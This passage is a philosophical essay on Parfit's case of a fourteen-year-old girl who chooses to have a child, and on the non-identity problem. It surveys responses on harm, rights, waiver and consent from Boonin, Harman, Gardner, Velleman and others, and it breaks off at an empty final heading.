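# Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl and the non-identity problem

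## The girl's choice and the argument that it is worse for no one

The non-identity problem in moral philosophy concerns choices that affect who will exist. Some of these choices lead to worse lives than the alternative would have, but the people who live those lives would never have existed under the alternative. If their lives are still good for them on the whole, the choice seems worse for no one, and it is hard to say what the objection to it is. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the problem, and one of the cases he used to introduce it concerns a fourteen-year-old girl and her child.

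Parfit presents the case in a few lines of section 122 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A fourteen-year-old girl chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life. This will have bad effects throughout his life, but his life will, predictably, be worth living. If she had waited for several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Below, "the actual child" means the one she has at fourteen, and "the later child" means the one she would have had by waiting.

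Parfit then imagines people trying to talk her out of it. They tell her that she will soon regret having a child now, and that waiting would be better for her. She answers that this is her affair, and that she has a right to do what she wants even if it is worse for her. They then say that it will be worse for her child if she has him now, and that if she has him later she will give him a better start. She has the child anyway, and his start in life is as bad as they predicted.

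Was the advice about the child true? Parfit thinks not, at least as people would naturally take it. Had she waited, this boy would not have had a better start, because there would have been no such boy. (The words "her child" can also mean whichever child she has, and some philosophers build a solution on that second sense.)

Parfit published the general problem in 1976. His 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future* uses a version of the girl's case to explain a puzzle about nuclear risk. A risky energy policy may kill people two centuries from now who would never have been born under a safe one. The essay also describes a second girl, who will soon be sterile and can have a child only now. According to a note, Parfit adapted the first third of the essay from a 1982 article, so the example may be slightly older. In the 1984 book, the girl comes before the large policy cases, and Parfit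 adds that such pregnancies were becoming very numerous in the United States, citing a volume on teenage pregnancy edited by his sister, Theodora Ooms.

Parfit's verdict changed slightly between the two texts. In 1983 he wrote that we may still believe the girl "should have waited", and that her choice "surely can be criticized". In the book he says only that it would have been better if she had waited, and that most people who consider the case agree, though he cites no survey. This is weaker than saying she acted wrongly. Someone can think waiting would have been better and still hold that a girl of fourteen did nothing wrong by not waiting, perhaps because the decision was hers to make. Later writers often use the word "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the common reaction as the belief that, barring exceptional circumstances, her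 choice is wrong. The two judgements need separate treatment because explaining why waiting would have been better may leave open whether she acted wrongly.

### Why waiting would mean a different child

Every person grew from one egg and one sperm cell. A child the girl conceives years later would grow from a different egg and a different sperm cell than a child she conceives at fourteen, even if the father is the same.

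Parfit generalizes this as the Time-Dependence Claim: a person would in fact never have existed if his parents had not conceived him when they did. If they had conceived a few days earlier or later, the egg might have been the same, but a different one of the millions of sperm cells would almost certainly have reached it. Parfit suspects that there is no answer to whether that child would have been the same person. He wants a premise that nobody will dispute, so he weakens the claim and holds only that a person would never have existed if his parents had not conceived him within a month of when they did. The girl's delay of several years is far outside that margin.

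The words "in fact" matter because Parfit needs only a claim about what would have happened, not about what is necessarily so. Philosophers disagree about which features a person could not have lacked. On what Parfit calls the Origin View, Immanuel Kant could not have grown from any other pair of cells. On the Descriptive View, what makes someone Kant is a set of important distinguishing features, such as having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so a child of other parents who went on to write that book would have been Kant. But a defender of the Descriptive View has no reason to think that, if Kant's mother had remained childless, some other couple would actually have produced the author of the *Critique*, so both sides can agree on what would have happened.

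One could try to avoid the problem by identifying people by a much less specific feature, such as being their mother's first child. The girl's later child would then have been the same person as the actual child, with a better start. Parfit finds this absurd. He was the second of three children, and on such a view, if his mother had conceived no child when she conceived him, he would have been his own younger sister. Likewise, a son the girl might have had by one father and a daughter she might have had ten years later by another would be the same person, because each would have been her first child.

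### Why her choice is not worse for him

A life worth living is one that is, on the whole, good for the person who lives it. Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, describes it as a life that contains more positive than negative well-being. Such a life can include a hard childhood and lasting damage from it. Parfit stipulates that the actual child's life is worth living.

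Many people hold that causing someone to exist cannot benefit him, because a benefit must leave a person better off than he would otherwise have been, and someone who had never existed would not have been well or badly off. Even if they are right, we can still ask whether living a life worth living is worse for this boy than never having existed, and Parfit says that the answer must be no. If causing someone to exist can benefit him, then the girl's decision benefited her son by giving him a life that is good for him. Parfit regards both positions as defensible and does not choose between them, because the decision is not worse for the child on either, and so the advisers' second argument fails.

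### The argument in five premises

Parfit asked what the objection to the girl's decision could be. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), the American philosopher David Boonin recast the puzzle as a formal argument. His example is Wilma, who will have a blind daughter, Pebbles, if she conceives now. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a different child, who can see. She decides not to wait. Silvia Milano reproduces Boonin's five premises in her review of the book. Applied to the girl, they are as follows.

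1. The girl's act of having a child now, rather than waiting, does not make the actual child worse off than he would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been.
3. The girl's act harms no one other than the actual child.
4. An act that harms no one wrongs no one.
5. An act that wrongs no one is not morally wrong.

Premises (1) and (2) imply that she does not harm the actual child. Together with (3), they imply that she harms nobody. It then follows from (4) that she wrongs nobody, and from (5) that her act is not morally wrong. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Boonin accepts the conclusion.

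The conclusion is about whether the girl's choice was wrong, so it does not contradict the more modest belief that waiting would have been better. To contradict that belief, the argument would need a different principle, that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. Parfit discusses this idea in the form "what is bad must be bad for someone" and rejects it.

Premise (3) is a stipulation. In real life a pregnancy at fourteen may be bad for the girl herself, her parents, her later children or the taxpayers who help to support her, and Parfit grants that in her case we could appeal to the effects on other people. He moves on to other examples because the problem "can arise in a purer form". Boonin does not rest a solution on such effects because, as Milano explains, he requires a solution to be robust. It must work for every instance of the problem, and it is easy to construct cases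 in which nobody else loses anything. If the girl's family is glad of the baby and the burden on everyone else is the same whichever child she has, most people who thought she should have waited will probably still think so.

The five premises rely less than one would expect on the stipulation that the child's life is worth living. Risberg imagines that Wilma can have either a healthy son or a daughter, Dora, who will suffer terribly all her life. If Dora had never existed, she would have had no level of well-being, not even zero, and a very low level is not lower than no level. So Dora is not worse off than she would otherwise have been, and with the other premises unchanged it follows that creating her is not wrong either, a conclusion almost nobody will accept.

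Risberg reports a repair suggested by Boonin, on which an act is also harmful if it makes someone exist in a condition not worth existing in, when she would not otherwise have existed in such a condition. Risberg replies with a case in which Wilma, had she not conceived Dora at once, would have conceived her an hour later. Dora would then have existed in the same condition anyway, so Wilma's act is still not harmful under the amended premise. This difficulty is evidence that the premises, as they stand, prove too much, though it does not show which premise is at fault in the girl's case, where the child's life is good.

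### Must identity depend on origin?

Premise (1) relies on the claim that the later child would have been someone else. Clark Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* (2009), argues that this claim is much less secure than it looks. A child might have been born to your parents on your birthday, and looked and acted exactly as you did, but had a genetic difference that only a laboratory test could reveal. Wolf sees no reason to call this a different child. He also holds that a patient whose DNA was altered by gene therapy would still be the same person and still owe the hospital its fee. He concludes that "identity" is vague and has several senses suited to different purposes. For a lawyer reading a will, "John and Mitzi's fourth child" may be the only identity that matters. Wolf holds that Parfit's time-dependence claims are false in at least one sense of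 "identity", and that this is often the sense that matters morally.

The examples do not carry over easily to the girl. Wolf's imagined child differs from you in one invisible respect, but the girl's later child might differ from the actual child in sex, looks, temperament, father and upbringing. Wolf accepts that a large enough change in a person's defining features gives us someone else, so his case depends on the claim that morality calls for a looser sense of "identity". He chooses that sense to fit his conviction that it makes no moral difference which of the possible people come to exist. That is consistent, but it assumes a moral judgement that a solution was supposed to explain.

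Shamik Dasgupta's 2018 objection is more metaphysical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he rejects the rigid view that each person has one fixed essence, and holds that there are many entities "in the vicinity of" the child, some of which could have had a different origin and some of which could not. When we say that this child would not have existed if his mother had waited, we mean an entity that could not have had a different origin. When we say that an act is wrong only if it is bad for a particular person, we mean a different entity. If that is right, the argument seems to be a proof only because we use the word "person" for both.

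To accept either proposal, we must deny what most people find obvious, that two children with different genes, born years apart, are two people. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, gives a reply that does not depend on settling the metaphysics. Virtually everyone who thinks that Wilma acts wrongly thinks so even on the assumption that the sighted child would be a different person. A theory on which the two children are one person cannot explain that judgement, because people make it while assuming that they are two. The same holds for the girl. Parfit says in describing the case that she would have had a different child, and his readers still think that she should have waited.

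### Freezing, and the reply from probabilities

Parfit's one-month limit on when the same child could be conceived assumes that eggs and sperm cannot be stored, but fertility clinics can now freeze both. Suppose that the girl stores eggs at fourteen, her boyfriend stores sperm, and they use them ten years later. On the Origin View, the same egg and sperm would produce the same child. But a frozen sample holds millions of sperm, and nobody could know which one would have fertilised the egg at fourteen, so the chance of having the child she would have had then is close to zero.

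A frozen embryo is different because the egg and sperm have already joined. If the girl could have had the embryo frozen and carried it at twenty-four, she could have given this same child the better start. His troubles come from his mother's age, not from the cells he grew from, so the delay would have removed them. Compared with that option, having him at fourteen is worse for him in the ordinary sense. Parfit's case still holds, since in his story a girl who waits conceives later. But premise (1) is true only because we compare her choice with conceiving later.

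The philosopher Melinda Roberts disputes the claim of "not worse for him" on different grounds. Her reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length, concerns cases like one devised by Gregory Kavka, in which a couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child, whom Roberts calls Harry, has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the contract and conceived a child anyway, they would have done so at a different time, and Harry would very probably never have existed.

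Roberts points out that this compares a chance judged after the event with one judged before it. Just before the couple chose, Harry's chance of existing was tiny, and about the same whether they signed or refused, because it depended on one sperm cell among millions. If this chance is *p* and never existing counts as zero, signing offers Harry *p* times the value of life as a slave, and refusing offers him *p* times the value of life as a free person, which is more. So the contract can be worse for him. Roberts's reply has critics even in this case, but it does identify an easy mistake.

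It does not readily apply to the girl. The laws of nature allowed the couple to refuse the contract and still conceive at exactly the same moment, but the girl cannot wait several years and still conceive from the egg she has at fourteen. The encyclopedia entry likewise says that the actual child practically *could not* have existed if the girl had waited, whereas Harry only probably *would not* have. In the arithmetic above, the actual child's chance of existing is *p* if the girl conceives now and zero if she waits. However good the later start would be, its value is multiplied by zero, so the comparison favours conceiving now.

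Milano suggests a related way to resist Boonin's conclusion. On this view, a society that builds a dangerous power plant makes a bad bet on behalf of possible people, any of whom might, for all it knows, be born under either policy. We don't have that uncertainty in the girl's case either, because we know that she couldn't conceive in her twenties any child she could conceive at fourteen.

For cases that do not depend on probabilities, Roberts and David Wasserman argue instead that it may be less clear that the choice is wrong or makes things worse. Their main examples are children with an unavoidable genetic disorder. This argument is weaker in the girl's case because, if Parfit is right, most people who consider it think that waiting would have been better.

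## Whether the girl harms her child

A child the girl had later would have been somebody else, but it may not follow that she does her child no harm by having him now. Her advisers' claim that having him now will be worse for her child has a second meaning, on which it is true. Premise (2) of the five-premise argument, that harming someone requires making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, is also open to doubt.

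### Whichever child she has

"Her child" can mean a particular boy, or it can mean whoever turns out to be the girl's first child, just as "next year's champion" means whoever wins. In the second sense, having a child now is worse for her child, because her first child would have a better start if she waited. Parfit accepts this but denies that it explains the objection to her decision. Once the boy exists, "her child" naturally refers to him, and her decision was not worse for him. According to a familiar principle, a choice has something against it if it is worse for a particular person. The advisers' claim is true only in the second sense, which is not about a particular person, so it relies on a new principle that still needs a defence.

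Parfit illustrates the same ambiguity with a general who always makes his side the winning side. The general may do this by winning battles, or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, which takes no military skill. If the girl waited, she would improve things for "her child" in the way the turncoat improves things for "his side", because the phrase would refer to a different child. Parfit still thinks that waiting would have been better, but it would not have benefited the boy she had.

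Philosophers call a claim about a particular person *de re* and a claim about whoever fits a description *de dicto*. In *Voices from Another World* (2007), Caspar Hare argues against the view that only effects on actual people matter morally, and defends the idea that *de dicto* effects can matter too. In his main example, as Boonin sets it out, Tess regulates car safety. Her new rules make injuries less severe, but they also change how people drive, so different people crash. Jill has an accident and a minor injury. Without the rules, Jill would have had no accident, and Jack would have had a worse one. Tess has made Jill worse off, yet she seems to have done her job well, because her duty is to accident victims, whoever they turn out to be. Hare explains this by two facts. Tess's role gives her special duties to a class of people, and since her choice affects who is in the class, she can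 help them only *de dicto*. He argues that both facts are also true of a woman deciding when to conceive.

Boonin replies that this explanation would give a doctor opening a new practice a reason to pick healthy patients, since that would be better for "my patients". The doctor would be doing what Parfit's general does. Boonin also thinks Tess has her duty because she agreed to it when she took the job, and a prospective mother has made no such agreement. The second point is not decisive, since parents owe their children care whether or not they agreed to give it. But we usually think they owe it to the children they have.

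Boonin also argues that Tess's duty is to minimise the harm that victims suffer, not to make victims as well off as possible. If her duty were to make victims as well off as possible, she should steer accidents towards very healthy people, who might lose more and still end up better off than a frail victim would. He says that a mother who conceives now rather than later does not fail to minimise harm, because neither possible child would be harmed by being conceived. This claim depends on premise (2). If a bad start in life is a harm even to someone who could not have had a better one, the girl could have reduced the harm to "her child" by waiting.

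Even so, Hare's duty concerns whoever turns out to be her child. The boy cannot say that she could have done better by him. If the objection is to what she does to *him*, she must harm him *de re*, and we need a different account of harm to show that she does.

### Harm that leaves no one worse off

On a comparative view, harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On a non-comparative view, causing someone to be in a bad state is enough, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. In Parfit's 1983 essay, a drunken driver causes a crash in which you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and you would have gone to the trenches and died if you still had both legs. The driver saved your life, but it would be odd to deny that he harmed you, and Parfit says he is still to blame.

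Parfit does not think the driver example helps much with the non-identity problem. The driver could foresee an injury but not the war, whereas someone who understands the problem knows in advance that her choice will not be worse for the person she creates. Parfit turns to a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a facial scar. The surgeon does harm, knows that his act is not worse for the patient, and deserves no blame. Parfit adds that this shows only that the objection *might* be met, because the surgeon gives a compensating benefit and it is hard to say whether existence is one.

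The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in a 1999 article that some benefits cannot justify harm the way the surgeon's benefit does. In her best-known example, a rich man drops gold from a plane onto an island as a gift to its inhabitants, and a piece breaks one man's arm. The gold is worth so much that the man is better off overall, but Shiffrin holds that the donor has harmed him. She contrasts this with breaking someone's arm to rescue her from something worse. Creating the girl's child did not rescue him from anything, since never existing would not have been bad for him. The good things in his life are like the gold, and his bad start is like the broken arm. The cases differ in that the donor could have given the same man the gold without hurting him, but the girl could not have had this boy at any later age.

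The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses the girl directly in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004). She gives a sufficient condition for harm, not a full definition: an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. Harman groups these together because each is worse than life in a healthy bodily state, and in a note she extends the standard to a healthy mental state. She admits that it is disputable whether the girl acts wrongly, so she adds to Parfit's case that the girl knows her inadequate parenting will cause the child trauma and deep emotional problems. Harman counts these as the harm.

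Harman's stipulation matters because Parfit says only that the boy has a bad start with bad effects throughout his life. If this means neglect and lasting distress, her account applies. If it means a cramped flat, a poor school and a lower income than the later child would have had, the boy may be healthy in body and mind, and Harman's condition does not show that he suffers any harm. Many people who think the girl should have waited may be imagining the milder case.

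Harman argues that premise (2) fails even for people who already exist. She imagines a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better than it would have otherwise. He does not wish that the Nazis had left him alone, but they still wrongly harmed him. In her view, imprisoning him would have been just as wrong if they had foreseen the benefit and acted for his sake. She accepts that his lack of consent explains part of the wrong, but thinks that his suffering explains part of it too. The girl's child had no will to override when she conceived him, so the example is better evidence against premise (2) than for the seriousness of what she did.

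Boonin keeps premise (2) by distinguishing harming someone from causing them to be in a harmed state. If I push you out of the way of a bus and you skin your knees, he says, I have caused you to be in a harmed state but have not harmed you. One could likewise say that the girl causes her child to be in a harmed state without harming the child. But the disagreement is then about whether causing a harmed state counts against an act when the person could not have existed without being in that state, rather than about the word "harm".

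### Gardner's existence account

Molly Gardner wants a definition of harm that covers every case, and she thinks "causing a bad state" is inadequate. *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2015) gives two counterexamples. In the first, a brilliant physicist named Jeeves has a stroke that leaves him with average intellectual abilities. The stroke harms him, though average ability is not a bad state. In the second, Jones is blind until a surgeon restores some of his sight. His dim vision is a disability, which is on the longer list of bad states that Harman gave in 2009. Yet the surgeon does not harm him.

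On Gardner's existence account, an event harms a person S just when it causes some state of affairs T that is a harm for S. And T is a harm for S just when it meets both of these conditions:

1. T has an essential component in respect of which S can be intrinsically better or worse off.
2. If S existed but T did not obtain, S would be better off in that respect.

The word "existed" in condition 2 distinguishes Gardner's view from the comparative view. On the comparative view, we imagine that the girl had not conceived, in which case the boy would not exist. On Gardner's view, we imagine that the boy exists *without the bad start* and ask whether he would be better off. Asking the same question gives the right answers about Jeeves and Jones. Without his average abilities, Jeeves would have kept his brilliance, whereas Jones, without his dim vision, would not have had the operation and would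 be blind.

This boy might have existed without the bad start if his grandparents or an adoptive family had brought him up well. He would then have been better off in his health, his happiness or whatever else well-being consists in. On Gardner's account, the bad start is therefore a harm, and the girl harms him if she causes it. The account also covers the milder version of the case, provided that the poor school or the lack of money makes his life go worse in some such respect. However, if good care was available and she refused it, she made him worse off in the ordinary comparative sense, after he was born. We need Gardner's account for the part of his bad start that she could not have prevented once she had conceived him.

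Gardner says that such a harm gives a moral reason against an act, which other reasons may outweigh. Her Inevitable Harming Principle adds that, other things being equal, this reason is weaker the more the world would have to differ for there to be no harm. She imagines that a child with a genetic disease could be spared the harm by gene therapy after birth. The girl's child needed only better care, so by this principle the reason against having him may be stronger than the reason against creating the child with the disease.

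Boonin calls the account an advance on other harm-based views but thinks it fails. He first objects that harm in this sense does not matter morally. In the girl's case, the boy could tell his mother that she had done the best she could for him, but that he was worse off than in a world she could not have brought about. Boonin does not see why that would entitle the boy to resentment, an apology or compensation. He argues that we could accept Gardner's definition, rewrite premise (4) to say that an act wrongs no one unless it harms someone in the comparative sense, and still reach the original conclusion.

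Boonin also gives the example of Mort, who is mortal. Boonin supposes that Mort would be better off if he existed and were not mortal, which would mean that his parents harmed him by conceiving him. The same reasoning applies to everyone born without immunity to cancer or without X-ray vision. Gardner had already conceded in 2015 that lacking wings, or being unable to live to two hundred, might be a harm, though the reason against causing it would be vanishingly weak. Gardner (2019), in *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*, adds a distinction between causes and mere conditions, relying on other theories of causation. Conceiving a child who will be blind causes her blindness, but it is only a condition of her later illnesses and her death, just as the earth's magnetic field is a condition of an election result but not its cause. If the distinction holds, parents do not in general harm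 their children by conceiving them. The distinction seems to suit the girl's case, since Parfit says that the boy has a bad start *because* his mother is so young.

Boonin's other example is harder to answer in this way. Betty has a slight preference for having a child, and any child she conceives will be incurably blind. On Gardner's account, she harms her son just as Wilma, who could have waited, harms Pebbles. If the harm makes Wilma's act wrong, it should make Betty's wrong too, but Boonin finds it less plausible that Betty acts wrongly than that Wilma does nothing wrong. Gardner can answer that reasons for having the child may outweigh the harm, but Betty's slight preference is a weak reason. Parfit made a similar comparison in 1983 between the fourteen-year-old girl and another girl, who has more at stake than Betty.

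### The girl who cannot wait

In that essay the second girl is also fourteen and will also give her child a poor start. An illness will make her sterile within a year, so this is her only chance to have a child. The child's life will be worth living, and we may suppose that nobody else loses anything. Parfit thinks there seems to be no objection to her choice, so we need not ask whether her right to have a child would outweigh one.

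The first girl can wait, but her choice has the same effects on her actual child as the second girl's choice has on hers. If those effects are no objection to the second girl's choice, they are no objection to the first girl's. Yet Parfit thinks the first girl's choice is open to criticism, so the objection must have another basis. The girls differ only in their alternatives. The second could avoid having a child with a poor start only by having no child, whereas the first could have had a different child later and given that child a better start.

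In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) rebuilt the argument with adult women and a more definite disadvantage. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no early effects but kills at forty. She and her husband strongly want a child and cannot adopt one. Clare will have a child with the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Parfit says most of us would believe that Sarah does nothing wrong and that Clare ought to wait. Since Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, he concludes that neither harm nor a violation of the child's rights can explain why Clare's act is wrong.

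The premise of the 1983 version is that there is *no objection* to the second girl's choice. The premise of the 2017 version is that Sarah's act is *not wrong*, which is easier to accept but supports less. An act can be permissible despite an objection to it if the reasons for it are stronger. If a surgeon scars your face when he has no other way to save your sight, he does nothing wrong. If he could have saved it without leaving a scar and didn't bother, he acts wrongly, and the scar is part of the objection, even though it is the same scar in both cases.

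Parfit also says outright that Sarah does not harm her child. Harman would disagree, since Harman's list of harms includes early death. So the argument from Sarah and Clare works against the harm theorist only if a permissible act cannot also be harmful, or if there is no reason at all against Sarah's choice.

### Harm that needs a justification

Harman replies to Parfit with a similar pair of women. Tammy has a temporary condition and will have a deaf child if she does not wait two months. Patty's condition is permanent, so any child she has will be deaf. Harman counts deafness as a harm, so both women harm their children in the same way. But Patty can avoid this only by never conceiving, which is a much heavier burden than waiting two months. Harman writes that harm "never fully explains the wrongness of any action" if a full explanation must rule out whatever could have justified the action.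 When we say an act is wrong because of the harm it does, we mean that nothing in its favour outweighed the harm.

On Harman's method, the first girl's reasons to have a child now are the good things in the actual child's life and the girl's own wish not to wait. The reasons to wait are the good things in the later child's life and the harm to the actual child. Harman treats the good things on each side as roughly equal, which leaves the serious harm to weigh against the girl's wish not to wait. Waiting is, in Harman's phrase, an alternative with "parallel benefits without parallel harms". This argument requires that the good in a possible child's life be a reason to create him, which Harman accepts but many people do not.

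The second girl cannot have a different child later, so conceiving now is her only chance to have a child of her own. This gives her a justification that the first girl lacks, but Harman does not say that it is always enough. She says that whether Patty may conceive depends on how tragic it would be for her not to, and that the loss is more serious if she could not adopt either. The second girl might be able to adopt when she is older. So Harman's view does not guarantee Parfit's verdict that there is no objection to the second girl's choice, and it implies that there is at least some reason against it.

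That is not clearly a mistake, because a girl in that position might well hesitate, worried about what the child would go through.

Harman makes the same point about ordinary couples, who think about the harms that any child of theirs will suffer and usually find that the good in the child's life outweighs them. Parfit's stronger premise of 1983 is therefore open to dispute. It is still hard to deny that the case against the first girl's choice is stronger than the case against the second's, and the effects on the two actual children cannot explain that difference. Gardner's Inevitable Harming Principle does not explain it either, because a better start for either boy would have required about the same amount of change in the world.

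Harman's reply accounts for the difference, but only by bringing in the later child. Suppose the first girl could wait, but the later child would have an equally bad start. Waiting would then spare nobody any harm, and she would be in much the same position as Sarah. So whether she can justify the harm to the actual child depends on how a different child would have fared. The girl's child cannot complain, as the careless surgeon's patient can, that he could have been treated better, because the only way to spare him the bad start was not to have him.

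This concedes a good deal to Parfit, who says in the 1984 book that the objection must be that the girl could have given some other child a better start. But for Harman, the harm to the actual child is what counts against the choice, and the later child matters because his existence removes a possible justification. The two explanations lead to different conclusions if the actual child would have a healthy, ordinary childhood and the later child an exceptionally happy one. Harman holds that we have strong reasons to create the least seriously harmed child we can, but not the happiest, so she would find no strong reason to wait. The objection that another child would have had a better start would still apply. Parfit's own case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the boy has a hard life and the later child would have had an easier one.

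## Whether the child is wronged without being harmed

According to premise (4), an act that harms no one wrongs no one, so if the girl does not harm her child, she does not wrong him either. But wronging someone means failing to give him the treatment he is owed, for example by violating one of his rights, and it seems possible to do that without leaving him worse off.

James Woodward, one of Parfit's earliest critics, gave the best-known example of a wrong without harm in 1986. An airline refuses to sell an African American a ticket out of racism, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved this person's life, but the airline still violated a right. According to Hurley and Weinberg's *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015), Woodward explains this by arguing that people have specific rights, which we cannot simply add together into one interest in being as well off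 as possible.

The airline, like Parfit's drunken driver, could not foresee the benefit. Hurley and Weinberg borrow an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein in which the benefit is intended. A plastic surgeon anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her looks without asking. She may be better off even by her own standards, yet he has wronged her. These cases make premise (4) hard to accept as a general rule. But the airline could have sold this passenger a ticket and the surgeon could have left this woman alone, whereas the girl could not have given this boy a better start by waiting.

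### A right to a good start

One might still say that the girl violates her child's right to a good start in life. Parfit answers that even if the child has this right, the girl could not have fulfilled it, because she could not have had this same child as a mature woman. Some would conclude that she cannot have violated it.

The objector can reply that it is wrong to cause someone to exist if we know that he will have a right that cannot be fulfilled. The fault then lies in creating the obligation. Similarly, if I promise to repay you on Friday, knowing that I won't have the money, I am at fault for promising, even though I will be unable to repay you.

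Parfit answers this version by citing a letter to *The Times*. A middle-aged man had written in anger after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother had him when she was fourteen. He conceded that her youth had made his childhood difficult for them both, but he now had a good life, and he was outraged by the idea that things would have gone better without him. Parfit thinks that the politician was implying this and was right, but that the man's rights cannot explain why.

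Parfit compares the case to a marriage proposal. I have a right to privacy, but if I ask you to marry me and you accept, you do not violate that right, because I am glad that you accept and I waive it. The man who wrote the letter was glad to be alive and denied that what his mother did to him made her action wrong. If we objected that she had left him with a right nobody could fulfil, he could say that he waived it, which would undermine our objection.

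A waiver removes only the complaint of the person who gives it, and another son of a fourteen-year-old might refuse to give one. Parfit accepts this point when he discusses a community that uses up its resources, so that people centuries later have a lower quality of life. He says we can't assume that all of them would waive their rights, so an appeal to rights "may provide some objection". Similarly, when the girl decides to have a child, she does not know whether her son will feel as the man who wrote to *The Times* did.

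Parfit has another reason to think rights cannot be the whole solution. In a milder version of the resources case, the later people live much better than we do now, though not as well as other people would have lived if the community had conserved. He thinks no plausible theory gives them a right to an even higher quality of life, yet there still seems to be an objection to the choice not to conserve. A right to a good start has a similar limit, because it gives a mother no reason to wait if the child she has now will have a good start, even if a later child would have had a better one.

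### Glad to exist, and still wronged

The American philosopher David Velleman defends the solution that Parfit rejects. In *Persons in Prospect* (2008), he argues that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that having a mother of fourteen is not good enough. He thinks of human life as a predicament, because a child has to acquire the abilities he needs to live well, cannot do so without years of daily help, and will suffer if he fails. Velleman compares people who create a child to someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool. That person has a greater duty than the bystanders to pull the child out, and should have asked himself beforehand whether he could.

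The right does not protect the boy's interests, since Velleman denies that the start a person gets in life can harm or benefit him. The girl slights the importance of human life in general, and the boy turns out to be the person in whom she slights it. Velleman compares this to a decision to save money on public safety, which puts someone or other at risk. The person who dies as a result is wronged, even if he was near the end of a terminal illness and lost very little. The example shows how a person can be the victim of disregard that nobody aimed at him. The cases differ, however, because the officials could have protected this very man by spending the money.

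Velleman begins his answer to the waiver argument with an oddity in our reactions. We think the girl should not have a baby, yet once the boy is born we celebrate his birthday every year, without having learned anything new or changed our minds. Velleman explains this by saying that we think of the child in two ways. When we disapprove, we think of him under a description, "the child she had at fourteen". Love requires acquaintance, so it is possible only once he is there to be seen and held. His mother can therefore regret having had a baby so young and still be thankful for *this* baby.

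The boy can have the same mixed feelings and tell his mother that he is glad he was born but that she was wrong to have a child. His gladness could not have been a reason for her to have him, because it comes from an attachment to himself that depends on his existing. But she could have foreseen his complaint. Velleman thinks the child will probably complain once he sees what other parents give their children. The man who wrote to *The Times* did not complain, but Velleman's argument requires only that such a complaint would be reasonable.

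In a footnote, Velleman also questions whether such a waiver would be valid. Someone who can waive a right can normally choose instead to keep it and have it fulfilled. If a person who owes you something makes sure that you will never get it, and you release him because your only alternative is a pointless protest, the release isn't valid. Velleman admits that the girl did not take the better option away from her son, since he never had it. But the son still has fewer alternatives than people usually have when they waive a right, which makes his waiver doubtful. This seems too strict, because a creditor can forgive a bankrupt who will never be able to pay, and we don't usually doubt that this cancels the debt.

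### Whether later approval is consent

Parfit's argument about the letter relies on a view of consent that he set out more fully in his reply to Woodward. On this view, a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life does not violate her rights, because we can safely assume that she would have agreed. Parfit thinks we can assume the same of people whose lives are worth living. In *On What Matters* (2011), he suggests that when people cannot give valid consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways that they would later endorse.

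Hurley and Weinberg reply that this misunderstands what consent does. If someone walks across your land without asking, he wrongs you, even if he improves the property. An invitation would have made it permissible, but it is wrong because you have a claim to the land. A good guess about what you would have agreed to is usually not enough to make an act permissible either. If I redecorate your living room to your taste while you are unreachable in the Himalayas, I violate your rights even though you would have said yes. I may break into your cabin to survive a blizzard, but I could do that even if a sign on the door forbade it, so the permission doesn't depend on your hypothetical consent.

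The boy's endorsement might mean that, if asked, he would choose his life with its bad start over no life at all. Hurley and Weinberg compare this to a choice made under threat, and agreeing under a threat does not excuse the person who made the threat. The comparison is imperfect, since a robber takes away the option of keeping both your money and your life, while the girl took no better option away from her son. His endorsement might instead mean that he is glad she had him. That shows that his life is good for him, which nobody disputed.

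They also argue from Parfit's own position. Parfit thinks that the boy can be glad his mother had him and still agree that it would have been better if she had waited. If the boy's gladness does not cancel that judgement, it is unclear why it should cancel a claim that she wronged him.

These replies are persuasive about waiver, but they show only that the boy could keep a claim against his mother if he had one. Hurley and Weinberg hold that all people, including future people, have claims to respect that do not depend on how things turn out for them. They imagine Smith, who has a serious disease and sleeps with Jones without telling her. Jones and the child they conceive both catch it. If Smith had used a condom or waited until the danger passed, this child would not have existed. Hurley and Weinberg argue that Smith wrongs Jones and the child in the same way, by putting his own wishes ahead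 of their claims.

Smith shows the same disregard for Jones and for his child, but only Jones can say that Smith should have left her healthy. Hurley and Weinberg themselves make this objection to the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who says that parents must not let a dependent child suffer serious harm that they could have prevented. They point out that in these cases, preventing the suffering would have prevented the child from existing. To avoid the same objection, they have to say that Smith owed his child consideration, and that he could have given it by waiting, even though the child would then never have existed.

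For the girl's case, they use T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which we may treat people only in ways allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They find it plausible that nobody has good reason to reject a principle against children having and raising children in societies like ours. The girl is not competent to be a parent, and motherhood would hold back her own development. Her son can accept the principle too, even though he is glad to have been born. This argument for the principle is reasonable, but the part about the girl's own good does not help to show that she wrongs her son.

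### The mother's will

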